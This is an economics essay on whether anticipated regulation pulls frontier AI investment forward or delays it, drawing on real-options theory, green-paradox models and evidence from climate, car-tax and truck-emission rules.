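# How Anticipated Regulation Changes the Timing and Concentration of Frontier AI Investment

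## How an expected rule can bring investment forward

Anticipated regulation is regulation that firms expect but do not yet have to follow. A government may have proposed the rule, passed it with a later start date, or only hinted at it. Firms can react before the rule takes effect, and economists call these reactions announcement effects. A firm that expects stricter rules next year may hurry to invest this year, wait until it knows what the rules say, or carry on as planned.

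Investment in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models, and the chips and data centres behind them) is very large. NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, put capital spending by the five biggest cloud companies at nearly $800 billion for 2026 and $1.3 trillion for 2027 on the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August 2026. The argument here is that an expected rule concentrates such investment in the short period before the rule applies, and in the few firms that can move that fast.

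A related idea in climate economics, the green paradox, holds that expected climate policy raises polluting activity before the policy applies, because owners of coal or oil sell while they still can. *Should we be worried about the green paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2014) tested for this effect in the period before the US Acid Rain Program took effect. Coal prices fell, and power plants may have burned somewhat more coal, but they did not switch to dirtier coal. The paper concludes that market conditions and other regulation largely prevented the paradox, which suggests that an incentive to act before a rule applies does not always produce a rush.

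### One data centre

Suppose a developer plans a one-gigawatt data centre and intends to file for its permit in June 2028. On 1 January 2027 the government announces new security requirements for large data centres, which will cost this site $1 billion over its life. The requirements apply from 1 January 2028, but any site with a complete permit application by that date stays under the old rules.

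The year between the two dates is the window. More exactly, the window opens when firms come to expect the rule, so if the industry had good reason to see it coming in autumn 2026, it opened then. The trigger event is the act that decides whether old or new rules apply, here the filing of a complete application. For another rule it might be importing a chip or releasing a model. The clause that protects early filers is an exemption for existing activity, often called grandfathering, and it can be partial. (A vested right has a similar effect: it is a legal right to finish a project under the rules in force when the authorities approved it or the builder began it.)

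The developer files in November 2027 instead of June 2028. If it then builds the same site it would have built anyway, only sooner, that is retiming. It might also file for and build a second site, because a site under the old rules will be worth more once new sites have to meet the new ones. If it would never have built that second site without the expected rule, that is added investment. Both cases produce the same increase in investment during the window, but after the start date, retiming leaves a gap where the later investment would have been, while added investment leaves extra capacity. If the developer files and never builds, it has invested nothing beyond the cost of the paperwork, so a surge of applications, including Arizona's, may not mean a surge of investment.

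The effect depends heavily on which event triggers the exemption. Suppose the developer thinks the government is 70% likely to adopt the rule, so that escaping it is worth about $700 million in expectation. If filing were enough to qualify, doing so early might cost a few tens of millions of dollars in fees, consultants and land options, far less than the exemption is worth. But if the exemption covered only sites already in operation, the developer would have to bring forward the construction itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a typical cost of around $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. At a financing cost of 8% a year, tying up that sum one year sooner costs $2.4 billion. The developer would forgo the exemption unless opening earlier brought in enough revenue to cover the difference.

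### Two kinds of concentration

"Concentrated investment" can mean bunching in time, where an unusually large share of investment falls inside the window, or concentration across firms, where a few firms hold a growing share of investment or capacity. Either can happen without the other. Suppose five firms, A to E, would each invest 10 in the window year and 10 in the year after if they expected no rule.

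| Case | Total, window year | Total, year after | Share of A and B, window year | Share of A and B, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule expected | 50 | 50 | 40% | 40% |
| All five firms move 6 forward | 80 | 20 | 40% | 40% |
| A and B invest 19 a year, the others 4 | 50 | 50 | 76% | 76% |
| Only A and B move 8 forward | 66 | 34 | 55% | 40% |

Investment bunches when all five firms hurry equally, but nobody's share changes. If A and B instead crowd out the rest at a steady pace, their share nearly doubles without any bunching. In the bottom row, A and B only invest earlier. They look dominant inside the window, but over the two years they invest exactly as much as they would have anyway. This row is the most likely to mislead, because data from the window alone would look like evidence of a lasting shift in market structure.

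### How fast each part of AI investment can move

Frontier AI investment has at least five parts: raising money, ordering chips, building and powering data centres, training models and releasing them. Their lead times run from days to years. If a part's lead time is longer than the time left before the expected rule takes effect, firms can bring forward only the paperwork and the orders.

Large funding rounds take months. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) describes a deal that had been in the works for months when it closed at the end of March 2026. Even then, $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. But the round did grow late in the process, from an initial $110 billion, according to Engadget's *OpenAI secures another $122 billion in funding from Amazon, NVIDIA, SoftBank*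 (2026). In a short window, a company can probably enlarge an open round more easily than a rival can start one.

A buyer can sign a chip order in a day, but delivery is slow. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reports a JPMorgan analyst's estimate that lead times for NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra processors were "quarters, not months". Amazon's cloud business is taking 2 million additional processors over about two years, and NVIDIA expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028, when its fiscal year ends. Commitments can also grow much faster than deliveries. In a single quarter of 2026, NVIDIA (2026) raised its supply and capacity commitments from $119 billion to $279 billion, while its revenue grew by 18%. (The company attributes the increase to future demand, so this is not evidence of a rush before a rule.) Because chips arrive long after they are ordered, a rule based on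 the order date would exempt many chips that a rule based on the import date would cover.

Data centres take even longer, though estimates vary widely. Among the large US sites that Epoch AI tracks, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranges from 1 to 3.6 years, and the low figure is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest sites. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports 18 to 24 months for the building shell in most US markets, but an average of four years for a power connection, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. In northern Virginia, the average wait for a 100-megawatt connection is seven years.

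These figures conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI measures from visible land clearing or a local permit, whereas the wait for power starts with the developer's first request to the utility, which can come much earlier. Epoch AI also follows the largest projects, whose owners can pay for speed. But it assumes by default that 150 days pass between a finished roof and first operation, so even a building roofed by announcement day would use up about five months of the window.

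Generating power on site is one way around the utility, but turbines also have long waiting times. The head of Mitsubishi Power's regional business put delivery times at five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). EUCI, an energy-industry training company, gives about three years for Siemens Energy. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy aims to turn reservations into firm orders within six to 12 months on average, so here too a buyer can hold a place in the queue well before committing to a turbine. Plans can change even after construction begins, and Epoch AI cites OpenAI's withdrawal from an expansion at its site in Abilene, Texas, as proof.

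Economic models represent such delays as adjustment costs. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, imposes them on computing capacity, which limits how fast extra money can become extra computing power. (It assumes a single planner for the whole economy, so rivalry between firms plays no part in it.)

Training runs fit more easily into a one-year window. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. However, the final run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs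 behind released models. The shares were 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, both Chinese developers. Most of the rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. If the trigger event were the start of a large final run, a developer would have done much of its spending by then.

Release has the shortest lead time. Epoch AI notes that models are announced weeks or months after training ends. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and published the model's *System Card* (2026), its report on capabilities and risks, six weeks later. Outside testers have access for part of that interval. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, compiled by miclchen with an AI model's help and then spot-checked, lists access periods from three working days for the British government's testers with Claude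 Opus 4.6 to about four weeks for the evaluation group METR with GPT-5. The EU's code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks.

Government access could lengthen the time before a model's release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note on a US order of June 2026, advises developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for this access, although the scheme is voluntary. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean W. Ball, who argues that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, which makes delay expensive. A developer in a hurry can bring a release forward by days or weeks, partly by cutting testing time.

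### The argument in six premises

Put in full, the argument needs all of these:

1. Firms expect a stricter rule.
2. Investing before the rule applies escapes part of its cost.
3. That saving exceeds the value of waiting, which is what a firm gains by delaying an irreversible investment until it knows more.
4. Firms can reach the trigger event within the window.
5. Fear of rivals adds pressure. Economists call it preemption when a firm acts early because a rival who acted first would take the gain.
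6. Only a few firms can act in time.

Only the first four conditions are needed for investment to bunch in time. Preemption makes the bunching stronger, and the limit on who can act concentrates the investment in fewer firms.

Firms that do not expect a rule have no reason to invest before it arrives. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes what appears to be an unexpected restriction. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the US government restricted it shortly afterwards over a cybersecurity flaw, and the restrictions ended on 30 June. Firms can also read the same signal differently. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the June order on early government access, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening lines. A developer who believes those lines has no reason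 to invest early, but Skadden thinks the order's voluntary framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

If the rule covers old and new sites alike, developers gain nothing by building early to avoid it. The expected cost applies to a data centre built this year just as it does to one built next year, and may deter some developers from building at all.

If waiting is worth more than the saving from investing early, the effect reverses. Investment dips before the rule takes effect and bunches afterwards, once firms know what to build. The value of waiting depends on how much of the spending is sunk, meaning that the firm cannot recover it if plans or rules change. A half-finished building in the wrong place is close to a total loss, but NVIDIA says that other customers could take over its chips, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. Epoch AI estimates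 that computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of the $44 billion cost of a gigawatt of server capacity. If that hardware keeps its resale value, a firm that invests early risks much less than the full cost of a data centre.

If firms cannot add capacity within the window, they may rush to file applications, make reservations and place orders, but the capacity arrives when it would have anyway. A supply shortage can have the same result for the industry as a whole. NVIDIA said that its customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling of its growth, but that it expected revenue to rise by only about 70% in fiscal 2028 because it could not make enough. When every chip is already sold, a firm that gets its chips earlier mostly delays another firm's delivery. Total investment then hardly bunches, but firms' shares of it can still shift, as in the table's third case.

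The argument is weaker if firms do not fear their rivals, but it still holds because each firm can save by investing before the rule takes effect. The harder problem is that AI developers were already racing each other before anyone proposed a rule. Only the extra pressure from the deadline can be attributed to the expected rule, and a developer already moving as fast as it can has little room to speed up.

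If many firms can invest before the deadline, investment clusters ahead of it and market shares stay roughly the same. But many may not be able to. NVIDIA warns that less-capitalized companies may struggle to finance large projects, while it expects the big cloud providers to keep securing land, power and buildings on their own. However, the same report describes guarantees, capped at $105 billion, that back OpenAI's leases at a campus in Ohio. If suppliers lend their credit this way, more firms may be able to meet a deadline than have the cash to do so alone.

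## When an expected rule speeds investment and when it delays it

A firm that can build before a deadline may still choose to wait. Building early secures the old rules, but the firm gives up the chance to learn first whether the project is worthwhile. Economists have a theory of how to value that chance, which explains why the same expected rule can lead one firm to speed up investment and another to delay it.

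### What a firm gains by waiting

The usual test for an investment is whether its expected returns, discounted to today, exceed its cost. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) showed that this test fails when a firm cannot recover its money and could have delayed the decision. *Investment under uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) is the textbook treatment of the theory.

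Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At 10% interest the factory is worth $1,100, so building it now gains the firm $300. But a firm that waits a year, and builds only if the price has risen, can expect to gain $386 in today's money, so it should wait even though building now would be profitable.

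*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) reports simulations in which, under reasonable assumptions, it is best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. But the firm earns nothing from the project while it waits. If Pindyck's factory cost less than $642, the lost revenue would outweigh the value of the information gained by waiting, and the firm should build at once.

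Some firms cannot delay investing. Pindyck mentions a company whose patent or mineral lease is about to expire, and one that expects a competitor to enter a market with room for only one firm. A rule that exempts existing projects works much like an expiring lease, because the right to build on the old terms ends on a known date.

Fast technical progress can make waiting more attractive. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari 2026) models a company deciding whether to deploy AI throughout its business now, run a cheap pilot, or do nothing until next year. A system installed today benefits from only part of the improvement in later AI models. If that part is small, faster progress raises the payoff from waiting more than it raises the payoff from deploying, and the company does best to experiment now and commit later. Tewari, a venture investor, leaves out rivals and limits on finance, so the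 model fits an insurer buying AI software better than it fits a frontier developer. But anyone who orders chips faces a similar problem, because next year's chips will be better.

### One project and one possible rule

Take a project that costs 100. Next year the firm will learn whether the project is worth 150 or 70, and the two are equally likely. If the firm builds now, it gets 110 on average and gains 10. If it waits, it builds only when the answer is 150, which gains it 50 half the time, or 25 on average. So the value of waiting is 15. (This ignores interest and any revenue lost during the year.)

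The firm now also faces a probability p that the government will introduce a rule next year that adds 40 to the project's cost. A firm that has waited still builds if the project is worth 150, because it gains 10 even under the rule. Its expected gain is therefore half of 50 − 40p, which is 25 − 20p.

The value of building now depends on whether the rule exempts existing projects. If it does, building now is still worth 10, which beats waiting once p exceeds 0.75. If it doesn't, building now is worth only 10 − 40p.

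| Chance of the rule | Build now, existing projects exempt | Build now, no exemption | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| 25% | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 50% | 10 | −10 | 15 |
| 75% | 10 | −20 | 10 |
| 100% | 10 | −30 | 5 |

Without an exemption, waiting is always the better choice, and its advantage grows as the rule becomes more likely. A firm that builds early pays the extra 40 whenever the rule arrives, while a firm that waits pays it only if the project also turns out well, because otherwise it doesn't build.

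A harsher rule encourages the firm to build early only up to a point. If the rule adds less than 30 to the firm's cost, the firm waits even when the rule is certain. If it adds 50 or more, the firm would not build under the rule, so making the rule harsher has no further effect, and the firm still waits unless the rule is more than 60% likely. Even when the rule is certain, a partial exemption leads the firm to build early only if it spares the firm more than seven-eighths of the extra cost.

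The cost of delay matters more. If waiting a year also costs the firm 10 in lost business, the 75% threshold drops to 25%. If it would lose more than 15, the firm builds now even if it expects no rule, so an exempting rule doesn't change its timing. The leading AI developers may well be in this position if delay is as expensive for them as Dean W. Ball argues. An expected rule can change the timing only of firms that were close to indifferent between building now and waiting, and these need not be the firms at the frontier.

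All of this assumes that the firm is unsure about both the project and the rule. Suppose instead that it knows the project is worth 110. If existing projects are exempt, any chance of the rule, however small, is a reason to build now, because the firm gains nothing by waiting and may become subject to the rule. If they are not exempt, it is a reason to wait, because the firm can avoid building a project that the rule would make unprofitable.

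### What theory and evidence say about uncertain policy

Economists have reached both of these results in models of tax policy. Hassett and Metcalf (1994), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, point out that tax rates tend to stay constant for years and then jump, whereas prices fluctuate continually. Uncertainty about prices makes firms delay investment, but in their model uncertainty about a tax jump makes firms invest sooner, because a possible change reduces the gain from waiting. Simulations in the 1999 published version suggest that this kind of uncertainty can raise investment economy-wide.

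*Wait-and-See* (Stokey 2013) models firms that face a single possible change in tax policy. These firms instead stop investing until the government decides, then carry out the projects they had postponed, which produces a temporary boom. The difference probably depends on whether a firm can secure the old terms by investing before the change. The boom also makes these episodes harder to study with data, because a burst of investment around a policy decision might be a rush to beat the rule or a backlog clearing after it.

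*Follow the Pipeline* (Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It tracked nearly 43,000 rules that US federal agencies had proposed since 1995, and used a text-sorting algorithm to match their topics with those each company discussed on its calls with investors. The matches were used to estimate how many pending rules were relevant to each firm in each quarter from 2008 to 2021. Firms facing more pending rules cut their capital investment, had higher overheads and earned lower profits, even after accounting for the rules already in force. The researchers had considered the possibility that firms would instead step up production before the rules became final.

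Almost all the fall in investment came from proposals on subjects the agency did not normally deal with. Ordinary proposals had almost no effect. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that firms were waiting for clarity, because an unusual proposal is harder to interpret and its outcome is harder to predict. If that is right, rules for frontier AI should lead firms to wait a good deal, since few agencies have any record of regulating it.

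The study's data also give a rough estimate of p. About two-thirds of the proposals became final rules, after 21 months on average, and agencies withdrew the rest after 41 months. A firm in the example above using this average would wait, because it needs odds better than three in four to invest now. However, the study doesn't separate proposals that exempted existing investments from those that didn't, so an average decline could easily include some rushes to invest. Companies that attract many proposals may also differ from others in ways the controls don't capture.

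Uncertainty may lead firms to delay investment even when they are offered a generous reward for acting soon. In *Investment Responses to Tax Policy Under Uncertainty*, Guceri and Albinowski (2019) compared two very similar investment subsidies that one country introduced two years apart, first in a stable period and then in a very uncertain one. Firms highly exposed to the uncertainty held off despite the subsidy, while unexposed firms responded strongly. An exemption for early movers is also a kind of subsidy, so a rule that includes one may cause less of a rush to invest during general economic turmoil than in calm times.

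*The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Kanzig and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty with an index built from newspaper coverage. When uncertainty rose for reasons that had little to do with the economy, output fell, and investment and research spending fell further at firms more exposed to climate change. Uncertainty can also change what firms invest in. *Climate Investment Irreversibility* (2026) finds that carbon pricing alone mostly encourages reversible projects, and that firms commit to irreversible ones only where politics is stable. An AI developer that expects a rule but is unsure of its details has similar choices, such as renting computing power for a year instead of building a data centre that will last for decades.

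Some firms respond to a proposed rule by adapting to it early rather than rushing to invest before it takes effect. Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation*, studied banks during the long negotiation of Basel III, the international standards for bank capital. The affected banks lobbied against the rule and changed how they reported their finances, but they also changed their businesses before adoption so that the rule would affect them less.

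Some expected rules have had no visible effect on investment. California has passed a major groundwater law whose limits do not bind yet and will be tighter in some districts than in others. *Anticipatory Effects of Regulation in Open Access* compares neighbouring districts and finds no difference so far in how much water users extract or how much they invest in water-intensive activity. The suggested explanation is that users discount the future heavily. A firm that cares mainly about the next year or two has little reason to speed up or delay investment because of a limit many years away.

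### Borrowing before the rule makes finance dearer

The only reason discussed so far for investing early is to gain an exemption from the rule. *Financing and the Green Paradox* (Albuquerque, Kruttli and colleagues, 2024), developed further in a December 2025 draft, offers another. If lenders will charge more once a rule is in place, a firm can save money by financing its project beforehand, even though the project will still have to comply with the rule.

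The model has three dates. At the first, before anyone knows whether a climate rule will arrive, a firm can borrow at the ordinary interest rate and put money into a polluting project of fixed cost, such as a new oil well. It loses that money if it later drops the project. At the second date, the firm knows whether the rule has arrived and decides whether to go ahead. The rule would reduce the project's profit, and because this makes bankruptcy more likely, lenders would charge a higher interest rate. At the third date, the project pays out.

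The firm keeps spending early until one more dollar saves as much as it costs. With simplified notation, the condition is:

(1 − λ) × q × R + λ × q′ × R′ = R + ψ × I₀

Here λ is the probability of the rule. R is what the firm repays on each borrowed dollar in ordinary conditions, and R′ is the higher amount lenders demand if the rule has arrived. The firm completes the project with probability q without the rule and q′ with it. I₀ is the amount it spends early, and ψ controls how quickly extra early spending becomes costly, which prevents the firm from doing everything at once. The left side is the expected repayment saved later by spending a dollar now, and the right side is what that dollar costs.

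A small increase in the chance that the firm drops the project can remove its reason to spend early. In an illustrative case, the firm repays $1.05 per dollar borrowed in ordinary conditions and $1.15 under the rule. It always completes the project without the rule and does so 95% of the time with it. If the rule has a 50% chance of taking effect, a dollar spent early costs $1.05 and saves about $1.07 on average, so the firm spends something early. As the rule becomes more likely, the saving rises towards $1.09 and the firm spends more. But if the rule would make the firm drop the project 10% of the time instead of 5%, the firm no longer gains by spending early, because the cheaper loan doesn't make up for the risk of wasting the money.

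Albuquerque and colleagues give conditions under which the effect is sure to occur. They assume that profits are high enough for the firm to complete the project 97.5% of the time even if the rule arrives and it has spent nothing early. At even odds, the rule must then raise the cost of repayment by more than about 5%. Starting from a 5% interest rate, that means a rate above roughly 10.4%. So the model describes firms that are almost certain to build and expect the rule to make borrowing much more expensive. It does not contradict the theory of waiting, because a firm that is almost certain to build learns little by waiting. The early spending then makes the project still more likely to go ahead, since less remains to be paid, and for this reason the model predicts more pollution after the rule. (The model also lets heavy early investment make the rule itself more likely.)

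This result does not hold if financing will become more expensive whether or not the rule arrives. Suppose the firm in the example above must repay $1.15 for each dollar it raises later, with or without the rule. A dollar spent now then saves $1.15 even when there is no chance of a rule, so the firm has a strong reason to spend early. But as the rule becomes more likely, the expected saving falls towards $1.09, because the rule changes only the chance that the firm abandons the project. The firm still invests early because of the credit market, but the expected rule makes it invest less.

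The result also fails if the firm needs no outside money and its shareholders want the same return at every date. Capital then costs the firm the same whenever it invests, so investing before it has the facts gains nothing and risks wasting the money.

### Cloud companies and labs

A cloud company that pays for data centres out of its own earnings is in this position, so the financing model gives it no reason to hurry, though an exemption or a rival might. If the largest cloud companies' capital spending grows as fast as NVIDIA expects, some of them may need to borrow heavily, and the cost of borrowing after a rule would then matter to them. Shareholders could also demand a higher return from a company that faces strict regulation, which would have much the same effect as a more expensive loan.

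AI labs that depend on outside capital fit the model better. OpenAI is a clear example, given its 2026 funding round and NVIDIA's guarantees of its leases. Under the model, an expected rule also has a stronger effect on firms with volatile cash flows, and a young lab's cash flow is probably less steady than Amazon's. If so, this mechanism would speed up investment more at the labs than at the richest companies, which would count against the idea that an expected rule concentrates investment in the firms with the most cash.

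It is much less clear that labs meet the other condition. Investors could lose patience with AI for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as disappointing revenue or a fall in the stock market. A lab that fears this will raise money now anyway, and a higher chance of regulation would, if anything, make it more cautious about building. Investors may also charge more for funding as soon as a rule looks likely, which would leave the lab no period of cheap funding to exploit.

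The model also assumes that a firm puts money borrowed early straight into the project and loses it if the project stops. A real lab can raise money early and keep it in the bank. It then has finance on the old terms and can wait to see the rule before building, though it pays some interest or gives up a larger share of the company. Fear of more expensive finance is therefore a better reason to expect early funding rounds than early data centres.

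### Tests on the Paris Accord and the Waxman-Markey bill

Albuquerque and colleagues tested the model on two episodes in US climate policy. The first was the Paris Accord of December 2015, in which 195 parties agreed to limit global warming. Using emissions reports to the US Environmental Protection Agency from 2010 to 2020, they split firms at the median by greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue. They then compared how the two groups' investment changed after Paris, controlling for size, debt, cash and permanent differences between firms.

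The high emitters' yearly capital spending fell by 1.1 percentage points of assets relative to cleaner firms. The average firm spent 6.9% of its assets, so this was a drop of about 16%. The fall was larger at firms with volatile cash flows, as the model predicts. The average maturity of the high emitters' new bonds also fell by 1.7 years, which Albuquerque and colleagues read as a sign of tighter credit, although interest rates on new bonds did not rise significantly.

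Lower investment after Paris could also reflect simple discouragement. A firm that expects to pay for its emissions has less reason to build a polluting plant, whether or not it rushed to build one earlier. Unusually high investment before Paris would suggest that firms had rushed. The high emitters did invest slightly more in those years, but the difference was not statistically significant in any version of the analysis. The comparison also combines all the years from 2010 to 2015, so it can't show whether spending rose as the agreement approached.

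The study's choice of date is also a problem. The Paris Agreement imposed no carbon price on American firms. If it made later rules more likely, the years after it were also a chance to invest before regulation, and the model should predict more early investment in those years. Albuquerque and colleagues instead treat the agreement as the regulatory shock and the years before it as the time when firms would rush to invest. This is defensible if lenders reacted to the agreement itself, but the finding depends on that assumption.

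The study's best evidence that firms rushed to invest is that high emitters' emissions rose relative to other firms' after the Paris Agreement. The difference was 12% to 22%, depending on the version of the analysis, after controlling for the previous year's emissions. New polluting plants coming into service would cause such a rise, while discouraged investment alone would not obviously do so. However, firms that stop investing also stop replacing old equipment, which tends to be dirty, so discouragement might still explain the result. The study has no data on when individual plants opened, which could settle the question.

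The Waxman-Markey bill, which would have created a national market in emission permits, provides a cleaner test. The House of Representatives passed it on 26 June 2009, and Senate Democrats abandoned it in July 2010. Manufacturers in trade-exposed industries would have received free permits only if their industry's energy intensity, meaning its energy costs as a share of the value of its output, exceeded 5%. Albuquerque and colleagues compared firms above and below the 5% threshold in each quarter of 2009 and 2010. Their full sample had about 1,100 manufacturers, and a narrower one had about 380 with energy intensity between 1% and 9%.

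In the second half of 2009, betting markets gave the bill a high chance of passing. If the firms without free permits were rushing, their investment should have risen then, but the data show no increase distinguishable from zero. Their investment rose in the first quarter of 2010, by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points of assets compared with the other firms and with the start of 2009. That is a big change, since the average firm spent only 1% of its assets in a quarter. Albuquerque and colleagues explain the delay by the time it takes to turn a plan into spending. They also write that the difference ended after that quarter. That is true of the growth rate, but spending relative to assets was still 0.7 to 0.8 points higher in the second quarter.

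But the bill's chances were falling by then, so these could equally be shelved projects starting up again, as in Stokey's model. If firms had been holding back, though, they should have invested less in late 2009, and there is no clear dip then. Retiming should have left a gap in the second half of 2010, and there is none, although the data stop at the end of that year. The comparison also starts in the depths of the financial crisis, when some industries were about to recover faster than others. The quarterly spending figures fit both accounts, but equipment orders or the dates when boards approved projects would show which is right.

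The bill also provides evidence on the worry about lenders. Earlier research by two of the same economists with Ivan Ivanov found that, by the end of 2009, banks were already keeping more discretion over loans to the firms that would not get free permits. Albuquerque and colleagues take this as evidence that firms could anticipate more expensive financing. It may equally mean that part of the period of cheap financing was over before the Senate had voted.

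### Oil and gas companies invested less

Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023), in *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, found the opposite of a green paradox in the industry where one would most expect it. They estimate that stronger climate policy reduced investment in oil and gas production by 6.5% between 2015 and 2019. Their sample covers up to 117 listed oil and gas companies, which account for about 40% of world production, and a much larger group of firms outside energy.

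They began with a before-and-after comparison around Paris, much like the one above. Capital spending by oil and gas companies fell 22.6% relative to the other firms. Bogmans and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because the American shale boom had changed expectations about oil prices at about the same time. Both groups of economists therefore found that polluting firms' relative investment fell after Paris, but one interprets the fall as the end of a rush to invest and the other as a retreat from investing.

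Bogmans and colleagues also measured how much of each oil company's earnings calls dealt with climate policy, and tested whether companies that discussed it more invested less than others in the same year. A typical increase in this measure went with a fall in investment of about 3%. A typical increase in talk of uncertainty or risk around climate policy went with a fall of about 4%, as expected if waiting has value. The 6.5% figure comes from adding up the effect across companies. Earlier work on these calls found that financial analysts usually bring the subject up, which makes it less likely that managers were blaming climate policy for cuts they would have made anyway. This approach is more convincing than either before-and-after comparison because it doesn't depend on a single date.

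The study is strong evidence against a general tendency to rush, but it doesn't directly test the financing model, because a few companies may have borrowed early while the industry as a whole cut back. A carbon tax applies to oil from both old and new wells, so most climate policy belongs in the no-exemption column of the table. The study therefore provides little evidence of what the same companies would have done if every well drilled before a certain date had been permanently exempt from the tax.

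Bogmans and colleagues explain the result by comparing two models. In the first, a company owns a fixed stock of oil and pumps it faster when the government announces a carbon tax that starts in five years, an effect known as the green paradox. In the second, oil is plentiful and output depends on equipment that takes money and time to install. The same announcement makes that equipment less valuable, because much of its working life falls after the tax begins, so the company cuts investment immediately. The data fit the second model better.

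AI computing capacity is more like the equipment than the oil, because using a data centre today does not use it up. An expected rule should therefore discourage investment more the longer the asset lasts past the rule's start date. Chips lose their value within several years, and models probably sooner, so a developer could recover most of that spending before a distant rule took effect. Buildings and their power connections last far longer, so developers would be most likely to put off those investments if a future rule exempted nobody.

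## Rushes before new rules in other industries

Many rules exempt whatever already exists, unlike a carbon tax. A new emission standard for trucks usually doesn't apply to trucks already on the road, and a change in electricity pricing may let existing solar farms keep their old terms. Past rules of this kind give some idea of how large a rush can get and how much of it is investment that would have happened anyway.

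### The spike-and-slump test

The usual way to judge a rush is to compare the spike in investment before the deadline with the slump after it. If firms only moved investment earlier, the slump should be as large as the spike. A smaller slump suggests that some of the investment would not have happened without the rush.

The test has a weakness because a strict rule also permanently deters some investment. Let R be the amount of investment that firms retimed, A the amount they added, and D the amount the rule deterred. The spike is then R + A and the slump is R + D. The difference is A − D, so the test shows only whether firms added more than the rule deterred. Suppose companies buy 100 extra trucks before a deadline and 100 fewer afterwards. They could have retimed all 100 purchases, but the sales figures would be the same if they had retimed 60, added 40, and then dropped 40 later purchases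 because new trucks had become too expensive.

The test also requires a good estimate of what firms would have bought without the rule and enough data after the deadline to cover the whole slump.

A Swedish car tax is about as clean an example as one could hope for. In December 2017 the government announced higher road taxes for high-emission cars registered from July 2018, and rebates for clean ones. Chen, Tebbe and Weber (2026), in *Anticipation Effects in Vehicle Markets*, used records of every passenger car registered in Sweden from 2016 to 2019. In the seven months between the announcement and the start date, registrations rose by 22% among individuals and 25% among companies. Afterwards they fell by 19% and 24%. Most of the rush was therefore retiming, with a modest number of added purchases. (The rebate also attracted some buyers after the start date, so the difference isn't an exact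 count.)

Only petrol and diesel cars contributed to the spike, while people who wanted an electric car tended to wait for the rebate. Because a car's first registration triggered the tax, dealers registered high-emission cars before finding buyers and sold them later at the old tax rate. Chen and colleagues also found that high-income people and high-revenue firms rushed the most.

### The 2007 truck standard

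In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered its limits on soot and nitrogen oxides from new heavy diesel engines by about 90%, starting with the 2007 model year. Trucks with older engines could stay on the road unchanged. The EPA expected the standard to add $3,230 to the price of a large truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. The industry expected price increases of $7,000 to $10,000 on vehicles that can cost well over $100,000. Trucking companies were also unsure how reliable the new engines would be.

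*Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) begins with a model of how trucking companies should respond to a coming standard that makes new trucks more expensive. A company that buys just before the deadline gets a cheaper truck and can expect to earn more from it later, when the higher price of new trucks pushes up freight rates. Companies therefore keep buying until the extra trucks lower freight rates enough to cancel this gain. The lower rates also lead companies to retire their oldest trucks early. After the deadline, companies buy very little until the fleet shrinks to the size it would have reached without the rush. In this model, the rush changes only when companies buy trucks, because the long-run number of trucks depends only on what they cost under the new standard.

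They tested the model on monthly US sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest category, from 1991 to 2015. They estimated normal monthly sales from the size of the economy, the price of oil, the time of year and the year itself, then looked for months near the deadline when actual sales were unusually high or low. They couldn't find a good comparison market without a new standard. Canada adopted the same standard at the same time and Mexico followed a model year later, while US car sales respond differently to oil prices and the economy.

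In the seven months before July 2007, companies bought 4,452 more trucks a month than expected, or 31% of an average month's sales. In the seven months after, they bought 5,226 fewer a month than expected. In the published version of the study, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins put the total rush at 31,164 trucks, a little over two months of normal sales, and the resulting environmental damage at up to $118 million. The later drop totaled about 36,600 trucks, which is not statistically different from the rush. It may be slightly larger because the standard also deterred some buyers altogether.

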